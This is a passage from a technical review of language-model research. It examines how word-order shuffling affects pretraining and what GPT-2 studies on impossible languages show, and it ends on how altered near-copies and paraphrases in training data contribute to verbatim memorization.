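| Shuffled single words | 82.6% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Random words by frequency | 71.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| Normal, no positions | 63.4% | 57.2% | not tested |
| None | 65.7% | 56.6% | not tested |

Averaged over PAWS and the GLUE tasks that use accuracy, the fully shuffled model scored only 3.3 points below the normal one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that knowledge of which words occur together largely explains the success of pretraining. (The average leaves out a GLUE test on judging grammar, which they scored by a correlation instead of accuracy. Its results varied enormously between training runs.)

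By contrast, the shuffled models do badly on the agreement test, which uses the model's predictions directly, as loss does. The 65.4% for random words is little evidence that the model learned grammar, because it gives tiny probabilities to both verb forms, and the researchers warn that its scores are unreliable.

Models pretrained on shuffled text probably learn much of the missing word order from fine-tuning on normal sentences. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too and tested on normal ones, the normally pretrained model's score on PAWS fell from 94.5% to 72.0%, and the score of the model pretrained on fully shuffled text fell from 89.7% to 73.3%. On inference, the normally pretrained model's score fell only from 86.1% to 83.0%. So PAWS requires word order, which the models can learn from the task itself, while the inference test requires little of it. The normally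 pretrained model also learned every task from fewer examples, and its advantage was largest on tasks that depend on order.

So word order in pretraining greatly affected the model's own predictions but had little effect on most of these scores once the model had enough fine-tuning examples.

### Order that survives a shuffle

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the text used to train the shuffled models still had some order. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence from a model's internal states for those words. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the normally trained model, 71.8% for the fully shuffled one and 50.2% for the one without positions.

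That test is not conclusive. RoBERTa adds a list of numbers to each token to represent its position, and a classifier could read the order off those numbers even if the model had learned nothing about which orders are normal. But the researchers also found that in the models trained on shuffled text, the numbers for nearby positions resemble each other in a regular way. The models could not have learned this pattern from text without any order.

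They trace it partly to when the words were shuffled. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and these three tokens stay next to each other in the same order however scrambled the rest of the sentence is. A model that learns to predict the missing token between "books" and "lf" learns to use neighboring positions, which also helps with normal text.

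Ravishankar and colleagues tested the explanation by training very small models on 100,000 sentences, shuffled either before or after being split into tokens. The structure was clearer when they shuffled before splitting, but a trace of it remained when they shuffled afterward. They attribute this trace to sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", so a word is a clue to how far away the end of its sentence is. The trace disappeared when they kept only the sentence lengths and drew all tokens at random from the whole collection, and it returned when they drew the words of short and long sentences from two different distributions.

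Shuffled short sentences also retain information about the original word order in other ways. Many neighbouring words stay together by chance, and because no word may keep its place, a two-word sentence can only be reversed.

Sinha and colleagues found another possible leak in their own experiment. They had used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length were reordered in the same way, and a model could in principle have learned to undo the reordering. When they varied the seed and trained again, most scores hardly changed, and the score on PAWS rose from 89.7% to 92.0%. Their description does not make clear whether the seed changed with every sentence or only with every fifth of the collection, but the model clearly did not depend on a single consistent reordering.

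### Tasks that fine-tuning does not repair

The small average loss also depends on the choice of tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on harder ones, again with normal sentences:

| Task | Normal | Fully shuffled | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or an effect (COPA) | 61.6% | 59.7% | 55.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 72.8% | 60.4% | 23.5% |
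| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9% | 55.7% | 52.7% |

Working out what a pronoun refers to can require word order. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", "he" is Sid, because Sid did the explaining. If the two names are swapped, "he" is Mark. Both sentences contain the same words, so a model needs their order to find the answer. On WinoGrande, the pronoun task, guessing gives 50%, and shuffled pretraining reduced the margin over guessing from 12.9 points to 5.7.

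ReCoRD and WinoGrande, which have two of the largest drops, were both filtered to remove questions that a model could answer from superficial cues. This supports the view that the earlier tasks were easy to solve without word order. Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning often can't teach a model the word order missing from its pretraining data. The results establish this only for the amount of fine-tuning data in each task, since fine-tuning on enough normal sentences would amount to a second pretraining.

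### Impossible versions of English

A masked model gets the positions of all the other words for free. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 has to predict which word comes next, so a change of order affects its loss more directly. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, used such models to test a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. They made a set of artificial languages by altering English according to fixed rules. With spaces between the tokens, the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." becomes:

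| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | one scrambled order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | one reordering, repeated in every window of three tokens (or five, or ten) | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd | every other token, then the ones left out | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
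| Partial reversal | reversed order after a marker R at a random place | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | everything reversed, with the same marker | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Token hop | the verb loses its ending, and a marker for singular (S) or plural (P) follows four tokens later | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word hop | the same, four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

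Each group has its own control. The control for the shuffles is unaltered English, the control for the reversals is English with the marker R but nothing reversed, and the control for the hop languages is English with S or P directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

Kallini and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on each language, five times with different random starting points. The training text was about 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child might encounter, and the models went through it 10 to 12 times. The researchers then measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences in the same language.

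Clear differences appeared after about 500 of the 3,000 training steps. From highest to lowest perplexity, the order among the shuffles was:

1. the random shuffle
2. the fixed shuffles
3. the local shuffles, with higher perplexity for larger windows
4. unaltered English, with the even-odd language and the three-token windows not far above it

English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The reversed languages were much closer in perplexity to their control, and partial reversal gave slightly lower perplexity than full reversal. The hop languages had almost the same perplexity as their control, although the control's was again the lowest.

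### Random and reversible reordering

These comparisons do not all test the same thing, because some reorderings raise the loss of even a perfect learner. The formula for misspelled text applies here too, with *X* as the normal sentence, *Y* as its reordered version and *H* as the lowest possible expected loss on the whole sentence:

$$H(Y) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The middle term is the unpredictability of the reordering. A random shuffle makes all 9! = 362,880 orders of nine different tokens equally likely, so this term is ln 362,880, or about 12.8, which is 1.42 per token. For a sentence of 20 different tokens, it is 2.12 per token.

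The last term is the uncertainty about the normal order once all the shuffled words are known. It is small if the words allow only one sensible sentence. If it is 1.0 for the nine tokens, the lowest possible loss for any model rises by 11.8 in total, or 1.31 per token, which multiplies the perplexity by 3.7. The random shuffle was therefore bound to have a higher perplexity than English, and the result is not evidence about what GPT-2 learns easily.

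If a reordering is reversible, both terms are zero. Every sentence has exactly one altered version, every altered version has exactly one original, and the two have the same probability. The individual predictions may change, but their total need not. With invented probabilities for a two-word sentence:

| Sentence | First word | Second word | Product | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thank you | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 4.83 |
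| you thank | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 4.83 |

The fixed and local shuffles, the even-odd language, the reversals and the hop languages are all reversible in this sense, so a perfect learner would have the same total loss on each of them as on its control. The reversals need the marker R, whose random position makes the text less predictable, but their control contains the same marker. If GPT-2 has a higher loss on one of these languages than on its control, the cause must be in the model or its training, so these comparisons can show which languages it learns more easily.

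GPT-2's perplexity was far higher on the fixed shuffles than on English, even though the best achievable loss is the same for both. This may be partly because each sentence length has its own word order, so training on sentences of 20 tokens helps little with sentences of 21. A left-to-right model also has to start predicting a sentence without being given its length. Each GPT-2 model did learn something about the shuffle it was trained on, since its perplexity was lower on that shuffle than on the others. This resembles the result for RoBERTa on shuffled runs of words.

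Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 more easily learns languages with *information locality*, in which words that help to predict each other stand close together. The local shuffles fit this idea, because larger windows separate neighbours more. So do the reversals, which mostly keep neighbours side by side. The even-odd language fits less well, because it moves all neighbours, such as "He" and "cleans", half a sentence apart but was still among the easiest to learn. GPT-2 can use any earlier word in a sentence, and a simple rule that applies everywhere may be easy to learn even when it separates related words.

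The shuffles also reorder tokens rather than words, so the pieces of a word like "bookshelf" are separated. Ravishankar and colleagues showed that keeping the pieces together matters. Some of the difficulty of the fixed shuffles may therefore come from broken words rather than word order.

### Moved verb endings

Average perplexity is an insensitive measure for the hop languages, because they move only one marker per verb. If one token in 20 is a marker and the loss on markers rises by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.05. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the loss on the markers alone. It was lowest in the control, higher when the marker came four tokens later, and generally highest when it came four words later. From best to worst, the ranking was the same when they measured how much more probable each model made a marker in its correct place than the token after it.

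A marker that comes later has more text before it, so an ideal model should predict it at least as well. GPT-2 predicted it less well, which is better evidence of a learning preference than the average is. GPT-2 still learned the rule, and tests on its internal states showed that it tracked the subject's number in much the same way in all three languages.

The experiment does not show whether the models are biased against rules that require counting, because the control rule is also about position: the marker always comes directly after the verb. The comparison is between a distance of zero and a distance of four, and neither rule depends on phrase structure. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) cites a paper by Tim Hunter (2025) whose title states a similar objection to the whole study.

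### Shuffled English and natural Russian

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the experiment to 12 languages from four families. They used sentences translated across all 12 languages, about 10 million words in the English version, and trained each model three times. Their impossible languages were a full reversal and a set of reversible shuffles, which avoid the problem with random order. Before this, they repeated the English experiment on a smaller collection of text and got the same ranking of languages as Kallini and colleagues.

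In 11 of the 12 languages, natural text had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every measurement during training. In Italian, text with the two tokens in each pair swapped had a slightly lower perplexity than natural text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the other differences also faded late in training, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese. As in English, perplexity was higher for larger shuffling windows and higher still for fixed shuffles of the whole sentence.

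When the languages are pooled, however, the perplexities of natural and impossible languages overlap. Natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had a higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. A simple classifier that used only perplexity to separate natural from impossible languages reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would mean perfect separation. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has a soft preference for natural languages but does not sharply separate them from impossible ones.

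The comparison between Russian and shuffled English is less informative than it sounds, because it uses perplexity per token and each language has its own tokenizer. Translated sentences have the same content, so the fair measure would be the total loss on each sentence. Chinese, which had the lowest perplexity, used a tokenizer that cuts text into single characters. The researchers checked whether languages with more tokens per word had higher perplexities and found a correlation of 0.56 that was not significant. With only 11 languages, a real effect of this size could easily fail to reach significance. Even with a perfect measure, the difference in difficulty between some languages would probably be larger than the difficulty a three-token shuffle adds.

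Another of their experiments shows that an edit can make text easier to predict than normal. They rearranged only the words inside noun phrases, always in the same order, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". In all four languages tested, every fixed order they tried gave a lower perplexity than natural text, including orders that no known language uses, although the differences were not significant in three of the languages. Even imposing English's own usual order throughout gave a slightly lower perplexity than ordinary English.

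Yang and colleagues attribute this to the exceptions that a fixed order removes. English normally puts the number before the adjective, but it also has phrases such as "a beautiful five days". Once every phrase follows one order, nobody can tell which order the original had. In the formula above, the last term is now positive and the middle term is zero, so the lowest possible loss falls. Low perplexity on such text therefore doesn't show that a model prefers unnatural grammar. When the researchers shuffled the same words at random within each phrase, perplexity rose, which is also consistent with the formula.

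They therefore added a test that compares a natural sentence directly with its altered version. It measures how often a model trained on natural text prefers the natural sentence, and how often a model trained on altered text prefers the altered one. For the two orders that no known language uses, the models trained on natural text were more consistent in all four languages. For the other orders, the results were mixed in Italian and Portuguese.

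### Nine languages without a clear preference

Ziv and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a similar method. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each: a fixed shuffle of the whole sentence, a swap of the two tokens in each pair, a partial reversal, a full reversal, a marker three tokens after each verb, and a switch of the first and third tokens. All six alterations are reversible, and the controls contain the same markers as the altered text. They compared the perplexity of each altered text with that of its control, averaged over all of training.

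The natural version had the lower average in 28 of 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. In most languages, the two curves were nearly identical. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 doesn't systematically separate possible from impossible languages. They also found that perplexity varied much more between languages than between versions of the same language.

The total of 28 hides large differences between the edits:

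| Edit | Natural version easier |
|---|---|
| Swapped pairs | 8 of 9 languages |
| Full reversal | 2 of 9 |
| Switch of first and third tokens | 2 of 9 |
| The other three edits together | 16 of 27 |

A result of at least 8 out of 9 would occur by chance alone only 2% of the time. The pooled count is also a poor summary because it ignores the size of each difference. Switching two tokens at the start of a sentence can hardly affect the average, since the rest stays intact, but it contributes as many comparisons as shuffling the whole sentence.

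Ziv and colleagues apparently trained only one model on each set of training text. They report about 81 hours of computing at roughly one hour per run, and nine languages with six altered versions and three controls each make 81 sets. When two curves nearly coincide, a single pair of runs can't show which is lower. But repeated runs probably wouldn't turn a near tie into a large gap, so the lack of repetition makes the count of 28 less certain without casting as much doubt on the finding that most gaps were small.

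### Why the results differ

| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | 12 | 9 |
| Training text | about 100 million words of mixed English | translated sentences, about 10 million words in English | 90 million tokens of Wikipedia per language |
| Tokens | pieces of words | mostly pieces of words | whole words |
| Runs per version | 5 | 3 | apparently 1 |
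| Fixed shuffle of the sentence | much harder than English | hardest or nearly so | close to natural text in most languages |

Ziv and colleagues point to several technical differences that could explain the disagreement about the fixed shuffle, including their tokenizer, the amount of text and the absence of a warm-up phase, in which training starts with small adjustments. They argue that a real preference should not depend on such details.

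The tokenizer matters because shuffling pieces of words breaks words apart as well as moving them, while shuffling whole words only moves them. If broken words caused much of the difficulty in the other two studies, the gap should shrink with whole-word tokens, as it did. GPT-2 would then do better on unshuffled text partly because the words are intact and only partly because they are in normal order.

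The amount of training may matter even more. Kallini and colleagues report about 24 hours for each run of 3,000 steps. Ziv and colleagues used the same model size, number of steps and, nominally, number of passages per step, yet their runs took about one hour on graphics cards of broadly similar power. Faster software could explain some of this difference, but their passages may also have been much shorter, perhaps single sentences, in which case their models learned from far less text. A model that has learned only how often each word occurs has the same loss on every reordering, because reordering doesn't change those frequencies. Models early in training should therefore show small gaps, and Kallini and colleagues saw clear differences only after about 500 steps.

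Kallini and colleagues and Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on the fixed shuffle, because both teams repeated their runs and Yang's team reproduced the ranking that Kallini's team found. A good test of the remaining doubt would shuffle whole words before the tokenizer splits them, reorder all sentences of the same length in the same way, and train several models on each version until the loss levels off.

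The three studies disagree much less about mild reorderings than their titles suggest. Swapping pairs, reordering within short windows, reversing the whole text and moving verb markers all had small effects compared with scrambling the whole sentence, and studies differed on whether reversal raised or lowered the loss. GPT-2 can learn to predict text in a strange order nearly as well as normal text if the order follows a simple rule. Like Sperduti and Moreo's models, which learned to read words with sorted letters, it adapts to the form it trains on. Word order still matters, because a GPT-2 trained on normal English would almost certainly have a very high loss on the same reversed sentences that a GPT-2 trained on reversed English predicts well.

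## Altered copies of a passage in the training data

The GPT-2 models that learned reversed or scrambled English had no normal text to learn from. Real training data often contains a passage along with slightly different versions of it, such as a software licence with small changes in formatting or an excerpt that several websites have taken from the same book. Researchers call these fuzzy duplicates. They can use them to study how much a model learns about a passage's exact wording from altered copies, and whether it matters if those copies keep the meaning.

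Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a copy with one token in ten replaced has roughly 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy. They also conclude that memorization is mainly syntactic, by which they mean it depends much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. The evidence for the first finding is good, but the second rests on two tests that don't cleanly separate meaning from fluency.

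### Invented passages in real books

To get passages that no model had seen in training, the researchers had Llama-2 7B write 200 of them, each exactly 100 tokens long. They chose half at random and inserted each chosen passage into a public-domain book in ten places, once in its original form and nine times altered. They then continued the pretraining of each of four existing models with a single pass over the 100 books, about 8.8 million tokens. The models were GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which all have between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

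Afterwards they measured each model's loss on all 200 original passages and divided it by Llama-2's loss on the same passage, to correct for some passages being easier to predict than others. The AUC measures how well this ratio separates the passages in the books from the rest. This form of membership inference makes a fairer comparison than most tests on pretraining data, because the passages the model read were chosen at random.

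### The exact duplicate equivalent

The AUC is an awkward scale for comparing copies because each further copy adds little once the AUC is high. With GPT-Neo, it was 0.612 when a book contained only the original passage, 0.923 when it contained the original and nine copies that each had ten tokens replaced, and 0.964 when it contained ten exact copies. The altered copies therefore produced 88% of the increase that exact copies did, but this percentage overstates their relative effect.

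Shilov and colleagues therefore convert the AUC into a number of exact copies. They train further models on one exact copy of each passage, then two, then three and so on, and look up how many exact copies produce the same AUC as the altered ones. If ν is that number and *n* is the number of copies in the book, the exact duplicate equivalent of one altered copy is

$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{n - 1}$$

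The numerator and denominator both exclude the original, which is always in the book. In the run the paper works through, the AUC for copies with ten replaced tokens fell between the values for six and seven exact copies, and interpolation gave ν = 6.36. With *n* = 10, ρ is 5.36/9, or 0.60, meaning that nine altered copies affected the AUC as much as 5.36 exact ones. The average ρ over five runs is 0.65.

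An exact copy has a ρ of 1, and a copy that adds nothing to the model's memorization of the original has a ρ of 0. With 20 tokens replaced, three ways of scoring membership gave nearly the same ρ (0.452 to 0.455), although their AUCs differed. Changing the learning rate also had little effect on ρ.

### Replaced tokens

In the main experiment, RoBERTa proposed ten tokens that might fit each chosen position, and a program picked one of them at random. The positions differed from copy to copy. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the results were:

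| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copies) | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.895 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.856 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 (original only) | 0.612 | 0 |

ρ was similar across all four models, between 0.60 and 0.65 with ten tokens replaced and between 0.13 and 0.19 with fifty.

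The first replacements lower ρ the most. Changing a single token lowers it by about 0.10, and changing 10% of tokens lowers it by 0.35. One reason is that a replaced token also disrupts the context for the tokens after it. Scattered edits break up a text quickly. If a share *r* of tokens is replaced at random, a run of four tokens stays intact with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>. This is 0.81 at 5%, 0.66 at 10% and 0.52 at 15%, close to the measured ρ values of 0.78, 0.65 and 0.52. At 50% the two no longer match, since only 6% of such runs stay intact but ρ is still 0.19.

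It made little difference whether all nine copies had the same positions replaced or each had its own. Keeping the surviving text in one piece mattered more. For a given number of missing tokens, ρ was highest when the copies lacked only the beginning or the end of the passage. When 20 tokens were missing at regular intervals, leaving no run of more than four tokens, ρ was 0.38.

The same training made the passages somewhat easier to extract. Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the real one using BLEU, which scores shared runs of words from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.062 after training on one copy, 0.175 after ten exact copies, and 0.108 after ten copies of which nine had ten tokens replaced. Even after ten exact copies, the model continued only 4 of the 100 passages perfectly. A high AUC in this experiment therefore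 means that the passages left a detectable trace in the loss, even though the model could recite few of them.

### Inserted noise and shuffled pieces

A second set of altered copies kept all the original tokens but inserted random tokens between them. As a baseline, the researchers scattered the pieces of each passage through the training text, so that the model could learn each piece but not how the pieces fit together.

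| Altered copies | ρ |
|---|---|
| Pieces of 20 tokens, one random token between them | 0.83 |
| Pieces of 20 tokens, ten random tokens between them | 0.70 |
| Pieces of 20 tokens, scattered separately | 0.48 |
| Single tokens, one random token between them | 0.21 |

Separate pieces of 20 tokens have about half the effect of whole copies. The rest comes from links between pieces, and much of it remains when ten tokens of noise are inserted at each join. In the most extreme version, every second token is random, so no two original neighbours are adjacent, yet ρ is about as high as when half the tokens are replaced. The researchers suspect that attention lets the model learn to skip the noise, but they didn't test this.

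Changing the order lowered ρ more. Shilov and colleagues measure shuffling by the share of token pairs that appear in reversed order. A passage of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and swapping two neighbouring blocks of ten tokens reverses 100 of them, or 2%. When 10% of pairs were reversed, ρ fell to about 0.53. The researchers also shuffled blocks of ten tokens until half of all pairs were reversed, the average for a completely random order. This gave a ρ of 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same blocks were scattered separately, so keeping the blocks near one another raised ρ a little even when their order was wrong.

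This result also rules out the number of shared runs of tokens as the full explanation, since the position of a run within the passage matters too. Shuffling the passage in ten blocks of ten tokens keeps at least 70 of its 97 runs of four tokens, more than replacing ten tokens does, but gives a much lower ρ (0.44 against 0.65).

### Replacements that fit the context

To test whether meaning matters, the researchers first compared copies that used RoBERTa's suggested replacements with copies that used tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary of 50,265. Both kinds of copy had the same number of tokens replaced.

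| Tokens replaced | ρ, random tokens | ρ, fitting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Replacement tokens that fit the context always give a higher score than random ones, by 0.05 to 0.11. Shilov and colleagues call this difference small because replacing five more tokens lowers the score slightly more (from 0.65 to 0.52) than using random tokens instead of fitting ones (from 0.65 to 0.54). Fitting tokens reduce the score by about 15% to 24% less than random tokens do.

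*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier version of the work, interpreted much the same result differently. It aimed to design "copyright traps", invented passages that an author hides in a text to detect later whether a model trained on it. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. The AUC also fell steadily as the replacements became less fitting, which the researchers took as a sign that semantic coherence is important for this kind of memory. The 2026 paper compares the size of that effect with the effect of changing more tokens and finds that meaning plays a minor role.

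Neither interpretation is quite justified, because a word can fit the context without keeping the meaning, which is why Mattern and colleagues steered BERT towards similar words. The test mainly varies fluency. It varies the meaning of the whole passage rather little, since 75 to 95 of the 100 tokens are the same in both kinds of copy. It does show that nonsense tokens interfere somewhat with learning the words around them.

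### Paraphrases and shared tokens

The second test used real paraphrases. Three models each rewrote every passage in nine different ways, with instructions to keep the meaning intact but rephrase as if replacing the whole sentence. The researchers counted how many tokens, pairs of tokens and runs of four tokens the paraphrases shared with the original, wherever in the text they occurred. The last three rows are copies with random replacements, for comparison:

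| Altered copies | ρ | Single tokens shared | Pairs shared | Runs of four shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 37 | 17 | 8 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 56 | 31 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 48 | 29 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 88 | 63 | 33 |
| 20 random replacements | 0.34 | 90 | 70 | 42 |
| 15 random replacements | 0.43 | 93 | 77 | 53 |

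Even the most effective paraphrases helped no more than copies with a fifth of their tokens replaced by random ones. The measured values for what one would normally call rewording are 0.13 to 0.34. An Imperial College London announcement, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), says that reworded text can count nearly as much as exact copies, but this is true only of copies with a few tokens changed.

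Among the three sets of paraphrases, ρ rises with the number of shared tokens, and Shilov and colleagues infer that the overlap explains most of the effect. The evidence for this is weak because there are only three sets, and a paraphraser that copies more of the original probably also stays closer to its meaning. An explanation based on similarity of meaning would therefore predict the same order.

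GPT-4o's paraphrases share less with the original than copies with 25 random replacements do, by all three measures, yet their ρ is higher (0.34 against 0.29). Shared tokens alone can't explain this difference, so something else about the paraphrases must help. It could be either their meaning or the absence of nonsense.

The copies with fitting replacements help separate the effect of fluency from that of meaning, because they are fairly fluent but need not keep the passage's meaning. With about 26 tokens replaced, such a copy should keep as many runs of four tokens as GPT-4o's paraphrases do, and interpolating between the earlier results gives a ρ of about 0.39. The same method gives about 0.30 for the overlap of Mistral's paraphrases and 0.21 for that of Llama's. All three estimates are higher than the values measured for the paraphrases (0.34, 0.21 and 0.13). So fluency alone seems enough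 to explain why paraphrases have a higher ρ than copies with random replacements.

But paraphrases also reorder phrases, and shuffling the blocks of a passage lowers ρ a good deal even when most runs of four survive. The new order could therefore hide a benefit from shared meaning by cancelling it out. A clean test would need paraphrases and meaning-changing edits with the same overlap and the same order, which neither experiment provides.

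### A measure of exact wording

A more basic difficulty is that a paraphrase's ρ would be below 1 even if the model retained the content perfectly. The AUC is computed from the loss on the original's exact tokens, and that loss has one part for the meaning and another for the wording given the meaning. Training on an exact copy can lower both parts, but a paraphrase can lower only the first, apart from any words it shares with the original. How far ρ falls below 1 depends on how much of the loss comes from the meaning, which nobody has measured for these passages.

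One would therefore expect a low ρ for paraphrases both from a model that has learned the content well and from one that hasn't learned it at all. One could distinguish the two by testing the model on the facts in the passage, or by measuring its loss on a new paraphrase that shares few words with the ones in its training data.

A control experiment provides the best evidence that the effect depends mostly on shared tokens. The researchers repeated the replacement test with passages that Llama-2 had written at a very high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words nearly random. These passages are mostly nonsense, so altered copies have hardly any meaning to share with the original. ρ still fell with the number of replacements in almost exactly the same way as it had for sensible passages. If shared meaning had contributed much to the effect, ρ should have been higher for altered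 copies of the sensible passages.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim well, that a model's memory for exact wording depends mainly on shared wording, but it doesn't show that models memorize form rather than content. It also comes from very few models. The agreement across four model families concerns replaced tokens only, and both tests of meaning used only GPT-Neo 1.3B. In the replacement test, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo gave about the same ρ as the 1.3-billion one. A 125-million-parameter version gave a slightly higher ρ, which could mean that very small models rely more on surface patterns. The researchers say that the balance between form and content might differ in larger models or models trained from scratch.

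Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built a set of open models that allow a more direct test. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens, and inserted into the training text one randomly chosen version from each of many pairs of paraphrases. They also trained the same models without any insertions. Anyone can compare the two sets of models to measure how much the loss falls on the inserted version and how much it falls on its paraphrase. The second drop divided by the first would be a kind of ρ for meaning.

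However, the choice of pairs limits what this could show. Some come from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, where Liu and Soh found mismatched names or quantities in most of the pairs accepted as paraphrases. The rest come from PAWS, whose paired sentences share nearly all their words, so it is again hard to separate the effect of shared tokens from that of shared meaning.

### Shuffled sequences

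Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether a passage needs to make sense for a model to memorize it. They continued training partly trained Pythia models and inserted 256-token passages at regular intervals. The passages came from web pages newer than the models' training data, and each also had a version with its tokens shuffled. Each passage appeared 40 times in the training of the 160-million-parameter model and 20 times in that of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The researchers then prompted the models with short excerpts and recorded the longest stretch that a model continued without a mistake.

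On average, the models reproduced longer stretches of the normal passages than of the shuffled ones, except for the larger model at an early stage of training. With 128 sequences in each training step, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce about 12 tokens of a normal passage and 5 of a shuffled one after a single exposure. Larger batches reduced the figure for normal passages. Models further along in their training memorized more of both kinds.

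Loss showed the opposite order, with perplexity falling faster during training on the shuffled passages that the models memorized than on the normal ones. The two results are compatible because loss depends on the probability of the correct token, while verbatim reproduction requires that token to be the most probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the probability of a token in a shuffled passage from 0.00001 to 0.01. Its loss falls by 6.9, but some other token is almost certainly still more probable, so the model won't produce it. In a normal passage, a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the loss by only 1.1 but makes the token the most probable one. One wrong token ends a verbatim stretch, and a model trained on English can predict many of the words in a normal passage without having memorized them.

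This is consistent with the finding that altered copies work as well for nonsense as for meaningful text. ρ compares altered copies with exact copies of the same passage, so a passage can be hard to memorize and still have a normal ρ.

Huang and colleagues also found that meaning matters when a model recites a memorized passage. A summary from the Stanford AI Lab lists variations on the opening of the first Harry Potter book that all lead a model to continue with "perfectly normal, thank you very much", including one that replaces the Dursleys with "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive". When the researchers overwrote parts of the model's internal state, they found that some of the memorized words depended on features in the middle layers, such as one for characters connected with Harry Potter, while other words followed from the words just before them.

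The reworded prompts show what can trigger a memorized passage, whereas Shilov and colleagues varied the text the model was trained on. A model could store a passage mainly by its exact words and still reproduce it from a prompt that only resembles the original. The example is also an unusually famous sentence, and the training data may well have contained many variations of it.

### Near copies in a real collection

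This matters in practice only if training collections contain many near copies. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They took 100 passages of 100 tokens that each occur about 1,000 times, searched 5% of the collection for similar passages, and scaled up the counts. Besides its about 1,000 exact copies, each passage had on average about 3,000 near copies within an edit distance of 10, about 4,000 within 14, and over 20,000 within 50.

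The main text of the paper defines this distance as the number of single-*character* edits, but the methods section counts single-*token* edits. The token count must be correct, because the paper equates a distance of 10 with 10% of a 100-token passage, and such a passage has several hundred characters. To save time, the search also skipped any stretch that shared fewer than 50 tokens with the target. This is valid for distances of up to 50 tokens, because a stretch that shares fewer tokens needs more than 50 token edits to match the target, but the same reasoning would not apply to character edits.

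Real near copies are also effective. When the researchers repeated the training experiment with 50 real passages and their near copies from SlimPajama, ρ was 0.71 for distances up to 10, 0.67 for distances of 21 to 30, and 0.32 for distances of 41 to 50. The value of 0.67 is well above the 0.40 for invented passages with 25 tokens replaced, probably because real variations are clustered, such as a different name or an added line, and leave longer stretches intact. For instance, Wikipedia's articles about French communes follow one template and differ only in the name and a few details.

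The paper estimates that ρ is between 0.6 and 1 for each of the 4,000 near copies within a distance of 14. If so, they are together equivalent to 2,400 to 4,000 exact copies, several times the actual 1,000. This extrapolates from experiments that measured ρ with nine altered copies in a small collection, and further copies of any kind may have very little effect once a model has been trained on a passage a thousand times.

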